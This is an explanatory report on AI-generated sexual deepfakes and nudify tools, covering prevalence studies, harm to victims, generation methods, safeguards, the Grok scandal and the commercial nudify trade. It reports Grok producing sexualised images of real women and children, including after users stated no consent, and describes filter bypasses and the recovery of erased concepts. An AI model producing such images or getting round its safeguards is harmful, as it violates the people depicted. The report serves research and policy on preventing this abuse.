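# AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery: sexual deepfakes and nudify apps

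## What sexual deepfakes are, whom they depict and what harm they do

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is nude or sexual imagery of a person made or shared without their consent. It may be real, like a private photo that a former partner posts online, or fake. A sexual deepfake is NCII of a real, identifiable person made or altered with AI. The word "deepfake" dates from late 2017, when Reddit users began putting the faces of famous women onto the bodies of pornographic performers, which took some skill. Today a nudify tool, such as an app, website or chatbot, turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image within minutes. If the person is under 18, the result is also child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

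Newspapers often call sexual deepfakes "deepfake pornography". Activists object to the phrase because "pornography" implies consent and legitimacy (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). "Child pornography" has gone out of use for much the same reason.

Sexual deepfakes involve four different acts that are often conflated: making an image, threatening to share it, sharing it, and supplying the tool. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on his phone has not shared it. A blackmailer may threaten to publish an image that does not exist yet. Someone who forwards a picture to a group chat may not know who made it, and the company behind a nudify tool may never see the pictures its customers produce. These differences matter for both law and statistics. Ding and colleagues point out that several US states punish the creation of these images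 without making clear who along the AI supply chain counts as the creator. Counts of files on a website measure sharing, and surveys of children record only what the children have found out, so both methods miss images that stay on the maker's phone.

### Whom the images depict

The first widely cited count of deepfake videos came from Deeptrace, a Dutch company that developed deepfake detectors. In 2019 its researchers found 14,678 online, nearly twice as many as in December 2018. About 96% were pornographic, and almost everyone depicted in those was a woman, usually an actress or a singer. These figures are still cited, but they date from the era of face-swap videos on public websites and exclude still images.

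Women have remained the main targets as the technology has changed. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, searched eleven websites for sexual deepfakes of members of the US Congress. According to Ding and colleagues, it found deepfakes of 26 members, 25 of them women. Sometimes the software itself is biased. The maker of one undressing app from 2019 had trained it only on images of women, and it could not produce images of men.

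It is harder to establish whether most of the women are famous. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on 4chan, a largely anonymous forum site, where people post a photo of someone and ask others to turn it into a sexual image. They collected posts from January 27 to March 8, 2026, and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes among 49,874 image and video files. They estimated that 55.8% of the deepfakes depicted people who were not celebrities, and compared this with 4.7% in earlier work.

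The researchers sorted most of the material with software. They inspected a random sample of 200 videos, judged more than 98% of them to be AI-made sexual content, and so counted all 8,203 videos. They ran the images through a nudity filter and then a commercial detector of AI-made pictures, which flagged 13,539. That detector tends to miss real photos in which only the clothing has been changed, so the team trained its own classifier for these, which added 2,363 more. The classifier made no mistakes in validation, but it was tested on only 42 pictures.

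To separate celebrities from everyone else, the researchers had one AI agent, running on Google's Gemini, try to recognise the face and a second check the answer against the whole picture. They counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform as a celebrity. The agents were right on 88% of 100 images that the researchers had labelled by hand. If they were also wrong on 12% of the full collection, and every error ran in the same direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%, compared with the estimate of 55.8%. Errors usually cancel to some extent, so non-celebrities are probably still the majority, but 55.8% is only a rough estimate.

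The requests are stronger evidence. Of 16,876 requests on the board, 12,615 (75%) were for images of non-celebrities, and a classifier error of that size would still leave non-celebrities in the majority. The researchers could match fewer than a quarter of all requests to an answer, partly because they relied on face recognition, which missed unclear faces.

These percentages are shares of files and requests, so they are a poor guide to how many people are affected. The celebrity files showed about 2,700 people, and the ten most popular accounted for 16% of the files. Ordinary people each appeared in only a few files, which seldom spread beyond the thread where they were first posted. A woman shown in one of these files may never find out about it, and journalists are unlikely to write about her.

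The jump in the share of non-celebrities from 4.7% to 55.8% is weak evidence of a change over time. Earlier researchers used data from sites where celebrities were the main or only permitted subject. MrDeepFakes, a large marketplace for sexual deepfakes until it closed in May 2025, allowed only celebrities. Public libraries of downloadable AI models also skew towards celebrities, since a model of a famous face finds more users. The 4chan board has no celebrity-only rule, so switching to it would raise the share of non-celebrities even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

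Older evidence also points away from a recent shift toward ordinary people. In 2020 Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, investigated a nudify bot on the messaging service Telegram. In a poll of the bot's users, 63% said they were interested in women they knew in real life. Cui and colleagues do offer a plausible reason why the abuse of ordinary people may have grown. Training a model on one person's face used to take about 20 clear photos, which are easy to find for celebrities, while newer tools need only one. To show that growth, though, someone would have to compare counts from the same kind of venue at two dates.

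### Children: surveys and hotline counts

UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL ran household surveys of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was one child in 25.

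Researchers estimated the 1.2 million figure by taking the share of children in each sample who reported such abuse and scaling it up using population data and rates of internet use. The samples were nationally representative, which makes the estimate much stronger than most research on the subject. But one in 25 is only about 40 children in a sample of 1,000, and chance alone could move such a result by more than a percentage point either way. The true number may be higher, because children who do not know about an image cannot report it. The estimate covers 11 countries and does not directly measure abuse elsewhere.

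A similar-sounding Australian figure includes the victimisation of respondents' close friends. Cubitt and colleagues (2026) published a national study of adolescents, *AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation*. According to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary on the Australian politician's website, researchers surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18. At least one in 25 had suffered online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18 or had a close friend who had. Several respondents may have had the same victim in mind, so the figure does not show how many young people are victims.

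The American figures have the same problem. *Too many kids already know someone who's been deepfaked* (The Star, 2026) gives an estimate that as many as one in eight US children personally knows a target of a deepfake. If someone made a fake nude of one pupil in a school of 800, hundreds of the others could say they know a target. Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, asked young people whether they had been targeted themselves. In its study, published in March 2025, about one in 17 of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

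Thorn's newest survey, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), questioned 1,003 US minors aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025. Nearly half of the teenagers reported at least one kind of sexual interaction online. This figure does not show how common deepfake nudes are, because Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026) lists them as just one item in the category, alongside sharing real nudes and sextortion. The participants came from an opt-in panel, and a parent or carer had to consent. Thorn weighted the answers to match the census, but weighting cannot add children whose parents would have refused, and Thorn warns that minors who suffer severe harm may be less likely to take part.

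Hotlines count images rather than the children depicted in them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts assess reported and discovered material and get illegal images removed. In *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the IWF reports 4,586 realistic AI-made images for 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images it acted on that year. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI cases. In the first half of 2026, the analysts assessed 6,310 such images, as bdnews24 reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). This is roughly 40% more than in all of 2025, although Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives a slightly lower 2025 total of 4,512.

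The number of AI-generated child sexual abuse videos has grown faster. IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) put the number for 2025 at 3,440, a rise of 26,362%, which implies that analysts had found 13 the year before. The increase is alarming, but the percentage is so high mostly because the starting number was so small.

The IWF's analysts are finding more of this material, and it overwhelmingly depicts girls, but the charity cannot say how many children are involved. The same child may recur in large sets of images, and the IWF warns against reading its totals as numbers of individuals. Some of the material shows real children, including known victims of earlier abuse whose pictures offenders used to train a model, but a realistic AI image need not depict any identifiable child. Totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts may be recording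 a few AI images as photographs, because some now pass for ordinary, badly lit snapshots.

Smaller but more direct figures come from Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, where people under 18 in the UK can report sexual images of themselves. Since 2025 they have been able to indicate that they think an image is fake. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports in 2025 included at least one suspected fake, and 420 did in the first six months of 2026. The 2025 figure is about a fifth of the 1,894 reports the service received that year. The label depends on what the child believes and also covers edits made without AI. Some of the growth may come from children learning that the option exists.

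### Schools and South Korea

Two cases in the autumn of 2023 made parents notice the problem. In Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, more than 20 girls aged between 11 and 17 found that fake nudes of them were circulating on WhatsApp. Local boys had made them with a nudify app from pictures on the girls' social media accounts. A youth court later gave 15 minors a year's probation. In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that male classmates had made and shared fake nudes of them. One 14-year-old victim criticised the school's response and began campaigning with her mother for new laws.

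In both places the makers and the victims knew each other, and the source photos were ordinary. The girls had done nothing to set them apart from other teenagers with an Instagram account. It is less clear how common such cases are. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, 15% of high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school during the previous school year, but this figure too measures awareness rather than the number of cases.

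The same thing happened nationwide in South Korea. In August 2024 journalists uncovered networks of Telegram chat rooms, many organised by school or university, where members submitted photos of women and girls they knew and received sexual deepfakes of them. One channel had about 220,000 members. Users compiled lists of hundreds of schools with suspected victims. Teachers and women in the armed forces were also targeted. Parliament toughened the law within weeks.

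Police recorded 1,202 deepfake sex crimes in 2024, compared with 180 in 2023. Of the 682 suspects they caught, 548 were teenagers. Police had recorded only 297 of the 2024 cases by the end of July. The other three quarters came after the scandal broke, when victims had a reason to look for images of themselves and police had begun a special crackdown. The yearly totals therefore exaggerate how much the abuse grew during 2024, and the 2023 figure is probably low because few people were looking.

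### Sextortion with fake images

Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images. In the usual form, an offender poses as an admirer online, persuades someone to send a nude picture, and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays or sends more. A nudify tool lets the offender fake the picture instead, so even people who have never sent a nude can be blackmailed. In June 2023 the FBI warned that offenders were making sexual images out of photos and videos from victims' social media accounts or video chats, then threatening to send the fakes to relatives and friends unless the victims sent money or real sexual images.

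Blackmail with sexual deepfakes can end in the victim's death. In February 2025, a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide after blackmailers sent him an AI-made nude of himself and demanded $3,000.

It is unknown how much sextortion now relies on fakes. Report Remove received 394 sextortion reports in 2025, up 34% on the year before, and boys aged 14 to 17 accounted for 98% of them, according to IWF's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026). In these cases the child had sent a sexual image. By October 2026 the half-year count had already passed the total for 2025, and boys accounted for 95% of cases, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. The charity's analysts worry that extortion gangs will start using AI images, but the rise in reports does not show that they have. The victims in these reports are nearly all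 boys, while the AI-made abuse images the IWF finds are nearly all of girls, so a single policy for "children and deepfakes" may well miss one group or the other.

### What it does to the people depicted

Most research on victims consists of interviews, and much of it covers real and fake images together. For *'It's Torture for the Soul'* (2021), Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Many said the abuse had divided their lives into before and after. They also described the harm as ongoing, because an employer or a new partner might see the images at any time. The study is good evidence of what the harm can be like, but people who volunteer for such interviews are probably not typical of everyone affected, so it is poor evidence of how often the harm is that severe.

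Most young people seem to think that sexual deepfakes do harm. In Thorn's study of March 2025, 84% said that deepfake nudes harm the person depicted. One objection is that a fake reveals nothing private, because the body in the picture is not the victim's. People who make sexual deepfakes reason this way too. Asher Flynn and colleagues interviewed perpetrators and victims in Australia for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025) and found that perpetrators tended to play down the damage.

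Sexual deepfakes can harm the people they depict even when viewers know they are fake, as the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, suggests. In 2018 a pornographic video with her face spread from phone to phone across India. She could tell at once that it was fake, partly because the hair was wrong, but that did not protect her. Viewers who thought it was real thought less of her, and those who knew it was fake could still use it to humiliate her. After someone published her phone number, strangers sent her sexual messages. She went to hospital with palpitations, and she later wrote that she had begun to censor herself.

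Having to deny a deepfake is also a harm. The philosophers Regina Rini and Leah Cohen, in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), use the term "illocutionary wronging" for the way a deepfake forces its target to make statements she would never have chosen to make. A teenager who wants to clear her name has to bring up the picture with people who may not have heard of it. If she says nothing, people who have heard of it may believe it is real.

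Attaching a name to the picture makes all this worse, and some makers ask for one. On the 4chan board, Cui and colleagues found prolific producers who accepted only requests for people "in real life", or who favoured users who told them the woman's name and their relationship to her. There, 61 users with recognisable names posted a fifth of the sexual deepfakes, so a few people's preferences strongly influence who is harmed. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the British children's charity that runs the Childline helpline, says children who call about fake images are often frightened and ashamed.

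Some victims of sexual deepfakes leave online spaces for fear of harassment, which Ding and colleagues call a "gendered chilling effect". Women who have only heard about the deepfakes also withdraw. During the Telegram scandal, many South Korean women and girls took down their photos or closed their accounts. For a politician or a journalist, leaving means giving up part of the job. Interviews and news reports show that this happens, but not how many women have withdrawn.

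## How the images are made and what safeguards in AI models can prevent

In 2017, making a sexual deepfake took hundreds of pictures of the victim, a powerful home computer and some programming. Now it takes one photo and no skill. Whether anyone can prevent this depends largely on where the software runs. A company can block requests on its own servers but not in a program running on somebody's laptop.

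### From face swaps to repainted photos

The Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name swapped actresses' faces into pornographic videos. The software needed hundreds of images of both the actress's face and the performer's. A neural network learned to compress and rebuild both faces. After hours or days of training, it could redraw the performer's expression in each frame with the actress's features. The finished video still showed the performer's body, and neither she nor the actress had agreed to this use.

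In January 2018 a free program let people make deepfakes without writing code. Reddit closed its main deepfake forum, which had about 90,000 subscribers, on February 7, and Twitter and Pornhub announced bans the same week. The bans made the videos harder to find by accident, but people who had already downloaded the software could still use it, and dedicated sites soon attracted the audience.

DeepNude, a desktop program released in June 2019, could make a fake nude still image from one photo of a clothed woman in about half a minute. It was trained on more than 10,000 pictures, all of women, so it added a woman's body even to a photo of a man. The developer withdrew it a day after the news site Motherboard wrote about it, but copies kept circulating.

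Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having the model learn to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description. Diffusion models came into wide use in 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its files, run them privately and alter them. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, runs on its owner's servers, where the owner can check every request.

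A diffusion model can also repaint part of a photo. The user marks an area, and the model fills it with something that matches the surrounding light, skin tone and background. A shop might use this to show a coat in another colour, while a nudify tool uses it to replace a person's clothes with a fake naked body. The model has no information about the real body, so it generates a plausible one from patterns in its training pictures, while the face and often the room stay real. Both edits rely on the same ability, so a developer cannot remove it to prevent abuse without also losing the legitimate uses.

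### LoRAs of named people

Stable Diffusion could depict a famous actress from the start because its training data included many captioned photos of her, but it could not depict somebody's classmate. A LoRA (short for "low-rank adaptation") is a small add-on file that lets an existing model depict a new subject, such as one person's face.

A LoRA file is small because it stores far fewer numbers than the model it modifies. Much of a model consists of layers, each a large grid of numbers called weights. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, and ordinary retraining would adjust them all. A LoRA leaves them unchanged and adds a correction, which it stores as two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Multiplied together, they produce a full-sized grid of adjustments. The two thin grids have 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% of the original layer. The number 16 is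 the LoRA's rank. A higher rank allows a more detailed correction but makes a bigger file. These small files are easy to share, and one copy of the base model works with thousands of them.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models of real people, almost all of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Four fifths were LoRAs, which took about 15 minutes to make on a consumer-grade computer. Of some 2,000 models of identifiable people that the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women. A few users supplied much of the collection. One had uploaded 975 models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

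For ethical reasons the researchers did not run any of the models, so they inferred the models' purpose from names, tags and descriptions. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models as "sexy" and only 0.2% as "nude". These tags probably understate the sexual use, since Civitai banned sexual images of real people and an honestly labelled model risked removal. Some people wanted non-sexual images, and nobody knows what share of the 15 million downloads led to a sexual deepfake.

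Civitai restricted the pictures on its site much more tightly than the models that could make them. In May 2025 it banned models of real people, citing payment processors and new laws (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted celebrity models (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The ban made the files harder to find, but anyone who had already downloaded one still has it.

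LoRAs also matter less than they did, because newer models can work from a single photo without the user training anything. An image-to-video model takes a still picture, sometimes with a line of text, and produces several seconds of video of the person moving. It removes noise from all the frames together, which keeps the face consistent from one to the next. Both hosted and open-weight models can do this, but open-weight models dominate production on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied.

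### Safeguards, from training data to finished image

Developers can remove sexual images, or images of children, from the training data before they train a model, but many did not check their data. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study of LAION-5B. LAION-5B was a public list of nearly six billion links to captioned images, and developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel found 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to CSAM, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024, but this could not fix the models already trained on the original.

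Fewer than one in a million entries were suspect, which shows how hard it is to filter at this scale. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection also reported more than 120 images of known victims in NudeNet, a dataset that researchers had used to build nudity detectors. Even a model trained on no abuse images can generate them if it has learned from ordinary photos of children and from adult pornography, because it can combine the two. Removing the pornography from the training data as well prevents this in a hosted model, but the user of an open-weight model can restore the capability with a LoRA.

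Filters on a hosted model check the request and then the finished image before the user gets it. They make misuse harder, but determined users get through. Yuchen Yang and colleagues (2024) used a program to reword blocked requests, and it got past DALL-E 2's safeguards in more than half of its attempts. DALL-E 2 is now an old model, but a request can still be worded in endless ways, so the check on the finished image matters more. Neither filter offers much protection on an open-weight model, because the person running it can leave them out.

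Concept erasure is meant to build protection into the model itself. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Rohit Gandikota and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion to avoid a chosen concept, such as nudity, and it then produced far fewer nude images. Erasure would be the ideal safeguard for open-weight models if it lasted, but Minh Pham and colleagues (2023) tested seven methods and recovered supposedly erased concepts from all of them. The methods had mostly broken the link between a word and an image, so the model could still generate the image.

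People can also try to protect their own photos. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), Hadi Salman and colleagues at MIT made changes to photos that were too faint to see but caused a diffusion model's edits to come out visibly wrong. Such changes work best against the models they were designed for. Robert Hönig and colleagues (2024) tested similar tools that artists use to keep AI from imitating their style, and found that simple, widely available image processing defeated all of them. A teenager would also have to treat every photo before posting it, including those her friends take, and could do nothing about the ones already online. She might even be worse off if she trusted a protection that didn't work.

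Provenance marks record where an image came from. They may be a signed note in the file or a hidden watermark in the picture. Sites can strip the note on upload, and few show it even when it survives. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-made video with such a note to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was not real, in a description they had to open. Marks can help investigators trace an image to a tool and help a victim prove it is fake, but they cannot prevent the harm that Rana Ayyub suffered from viewers who already knew the material was fake.

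### What NIST recommends and what companies have pledged

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two voluntary guides in 2024. NIST AI 600-1, the *Generative AI Profile*, advises developers to check training data for obscene material, filter requests and results to stop child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery, test models before release and monitor them afterwards. NIST AI 100-4, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, reviews the techniques for preventing such imagery, including these filters, hash matching, which finds copies of known images, and adversarial testing. It presents them as layers of protection, none sufficient alone. Adversarial testing carries legal risk in the US, where a tester who gets a model to produce CSAM may have committed a crime.

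Companies have made firmer promises about children than about adults. In April 2024, ten companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and Civitai, signed the Safety by Design principles drawn up by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was not among them. The signatories committed to keeping CSAM out of training data and separating pictures of children from adult sexual material in that data. They also committed to testing models for child-abuse risks before releasing or hosting them, and to continuing to remove abusive models afterwards.

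Civitai's record suggests that such a pledge can matter. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on it designed for photorealistic images of minors. But it also hosted tens of thousands of models of adult women who had not consented, which the pledge did not cover. In September 2024 several companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, told the White House that they would remove nude images from training data "when appropriate", which lets the companies decide when to remove them.

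### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post had more than 47 million views before X removed it. The research firm Graphika traced the images to a 4chan community, and members of a Telegram group had been discussing how to make such images with Microsoft Designer, a hosted image generator. Designer already had filters, but a Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, later said he had warned the company in December 2023 that people could bypass the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model that Designer used.

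Microsoft then tightened the filters. The change reached every user at once, which is a major advantage of hosted models. But the images had already spread, and the change had no effect on those copies or on open-weight models. X blocked searches for Swift's name for two days, which few other victims could expect a platform to do for them.

### Grok

Users had to get around Designer's filters, but Grok's would have done little to stop them. Grok's developer, xAI, is one of Elon Musk's companies and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, Grok's image tools became available to all X users in December 2025 (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Users replied to women's photos with requests to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly, so the images were created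 and shared in one step.

On January 22, 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published an estimate that Grok had generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the method. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted from December 29, used an AI tool to pick out the sexualised ones, and scaled up the result. About 65% met its definition, which included people in underwear or swimwear. CCDH did not look at the requests, so the total also includes images of invented people and of users who had asked for pictures of themselves. The number of sexual deepfakes must therefore be lower.

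The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. With so few images, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. "At least" overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and some of the images may not meet a legal definition of CSAM.

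Other counts support this general scale. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Its reporters had two AI models sort 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the European research group AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and most of those people appeared to be women.

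On January 9, xAI limited image editing through Grok's replies on X to paying users. Non-paying users could still edit images with a button on X or in the separate Grok app and website. On January 14, X said Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. That rule applied to X, and the separate app reportedly kept producing such images, according to Engadget.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research group, counted more than 428,000 posts on X from November 2025 to April 1, 2026 that asked Grok for such images. Only about 15,000 of them came in March, though that is still nearly 500 a day. The restrictions are a likely reason for the drop in public requests, since there is little point in asking for something that no longer works. But users may also have moved to the app, where ISD could not see their requests, or lost interest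 as the craze passed. The count also doesn't show how many of the March requests Grok fulfilled.

ISD's total is also far smaller than CCDH's, even though it covers five months instead of 11 days. Either ISD's search missed many requests, or much of what CCDH counted came from requests that ISD was not looking for. Dividing one total by the other therefore does not give a success rate.

In tests by Reuters, Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said that they had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article was published in October but does not date the tests, so they may not reflect Grok's behaviour that autumn. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found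 explicit material still on Grok's platform. Old images that stay online point to poor removal, which is a separate problem from a filter that fails to block new ones.

### The investigations into X and xAI

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks, after promises of better safeguards in at least two of the three cases. Formal investigations have taken much longer. Canada's privacy commissioner finished his on June 11, finding that the Grok deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija (2026), in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*).

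The British media regulator Ofcom opened a case against X on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as still open at the last update, on October 14. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including NCII and CSAM, and for now has dropped the question of whether X kept children away from pornography. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but must first issue a provisional decision and hear X's reply. In February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The case therefore does not cover the separate Grok app, which the January 14 restriction did not cover either. Britain's data protection regulator is investigating both X and xAI under a different law.

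Vergnolle notes that the European Commission had not decided its own case against X by December 3. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Vergnolle, who studied how the two services are connected, argues that X should have included Grok. She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend.

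On November 23 Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary under consumer protection law. They allege that executives allowed sexual deepfakes in order to win market share, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). In its complaint, Virginia calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". The AI subsidiary blames "bad actors" and says it promptly tightened its protections, as Rankin reports. The courts have not yet ruled on either account.

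## How nudify tools are sold and what has been done to disrupt the trade

Somebody used a surviving copy of DeepNude to build a bot on Telegram. Users sent it a photo and got back a fake nude. Watermarked pictures were free, and users could pay about $1.50 for pictures without a watermark. Sensity investigated the bot in 2020 and found that users had publicly shared fakes of more than 100,000 women by the end of July. Many nudify tools still offer a free sample and charge a small amount for something better.

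MrDeepFakes opened in 2018, after Reddit closed its deepfake forum. People used the site to watch sexual deepfakes of celebrities or to hire someone to make one. By late 2023 it had about 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views.

Once tools could work from a single photo, customers no longer needed to hire someone to make the images. In September 2023, 24 million people visited undressing websites, according to Graphika figures reported in Fortune (2023). By mid-2025, more and more of these services could also turn a single photo into a short explicit video, according to *AI nudifiers pivot to video* from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

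### How customers find, try and pay for the tools

The fullest account of the current trade is the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). ISD's researchers searched the web and social media, followed links between sites and checked each candidate by hand. They found 181 websites, with about 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The visitor figure is an estimate from an analytics company that had no data for 21 of the sites, and it may count people more than once if they used several sites.

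The ten busiest sites received 161 million visits from December to February. Of these, 52.5% were direct, meaning the visitor typed the address, used a bookmark or followed a link that the analytics company could not trace. Search engines supplied 25%, links on other websites 16.1%, social media 3.6% and display advertising 2.7%. Visits from links in private chats often count as direct, so the figures probably understate traffic from Telegram and WhatsApp.

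Nudify tools are easy to find through search engines. When ISD searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, the first page of results on each led to nudify tools, often through articles ranking the "best" ones, including one on a site otherwise about crochet.

Many of the people promoting the tools are affiliates, who earn a share of what customers spend after following their personal links. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 study for Graphika, Patane found that probable affiliates had planted advertising PDFs on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. Search engines tend to treat those sites as trustworthy. Someone had also used an AI platform to mass-produce promotional articles, some supposedly about teen safety. One nudify service says it has paid affiliates $2.6 million, at up to 40% of sales, which would mean they brought in at least $6.5 million.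 Patane could not verify the claim.

Customers also recruit other customers. ISD found people on TikTok who said they got free credits for every promotional video they posted. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of six Reddit forums for AI-generated adult images, found that 1,543 of 17,386 users had mentioned a commercial nudify tool. Most of the ten busiest promoters shared referral links to more than one tool.

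AI chatbots have mostly not become another way to find nudify tools. When ISD asked six chatbots, including Grok, for a list of these tools, all six refused. On X, however, Patane saw Grok name and link to such services when users asked which app had altered a woman's photo.

New customers usually get one to five free images. After that, an image can cost as little as 10 to 50 cents with prepaid credits, and monthly subscriptions start at $9.99. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 sites screen by screen. Ten charged for a better place in the queue, and seven charged to remove a watermark. Five let their highest-paying customers connect other websites to the same model and resell its output under a new name.

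Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Only half mentioned that the person in the photo had to consent, and three of those did so only in their terms of service. Age checks are also weak. Of the 163 sites that ISD could reach from the UK, two verified that the user was an adult, 61 asked the user to click "yes", and 100 had no age check.

None of these researchers made images with the tools, so they describe what the sites advertise, which may differ from what customers get. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found that some advertised services never delivered the promised pictures, so some of the traffic goes to ordinary scams.

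The sites look most like normal shops in how they take payment. ISD found the names or logos of Square, Stripe, PayPal, Visa or Mastercard on many of them, though it did not check whether those companies handled any payments. In a closer examination of 28 sites, it found card payments that went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer fills in a familiar card form, but the site receives cryptocurrency, and the customer's bank may never learn what the payment was for. One site recruited people to accept payments through their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and Revolut, and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

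At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users buy inside Telegram, often through Apple's or Google's app store. Many nudify bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other in-app payments. Apple and Google ban nudify apps from their stores, but customers can still pay for the bots indirectly through the two companies' payment systems.

People also use Telegram to share the resulting images. ISD found at least 36 nudify bots there, as well as two image-sharing channels with about 74,000 members each. Some bots include directions to a replacement in case Telegram removes them. Groups that are shut down reopen under the same name within hours, according to AI Forensics research described in The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives*.

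### Who runs the sites and what they earn

Some operators appear to run several of the 181 websites. Among the 28 that ISD examined closely, matching site icons alone pointed to at least 12 groups of sites with a common operator, and shared servers and contact addresses pointed to more. An operator with several sites can aim each at a different audience and redirect customers if one closes. Owners are hard to find because 80% of the domains have hidden registrant details. One of the busiest services has company registrations in England and Belize, while its terms specify Estonian law.

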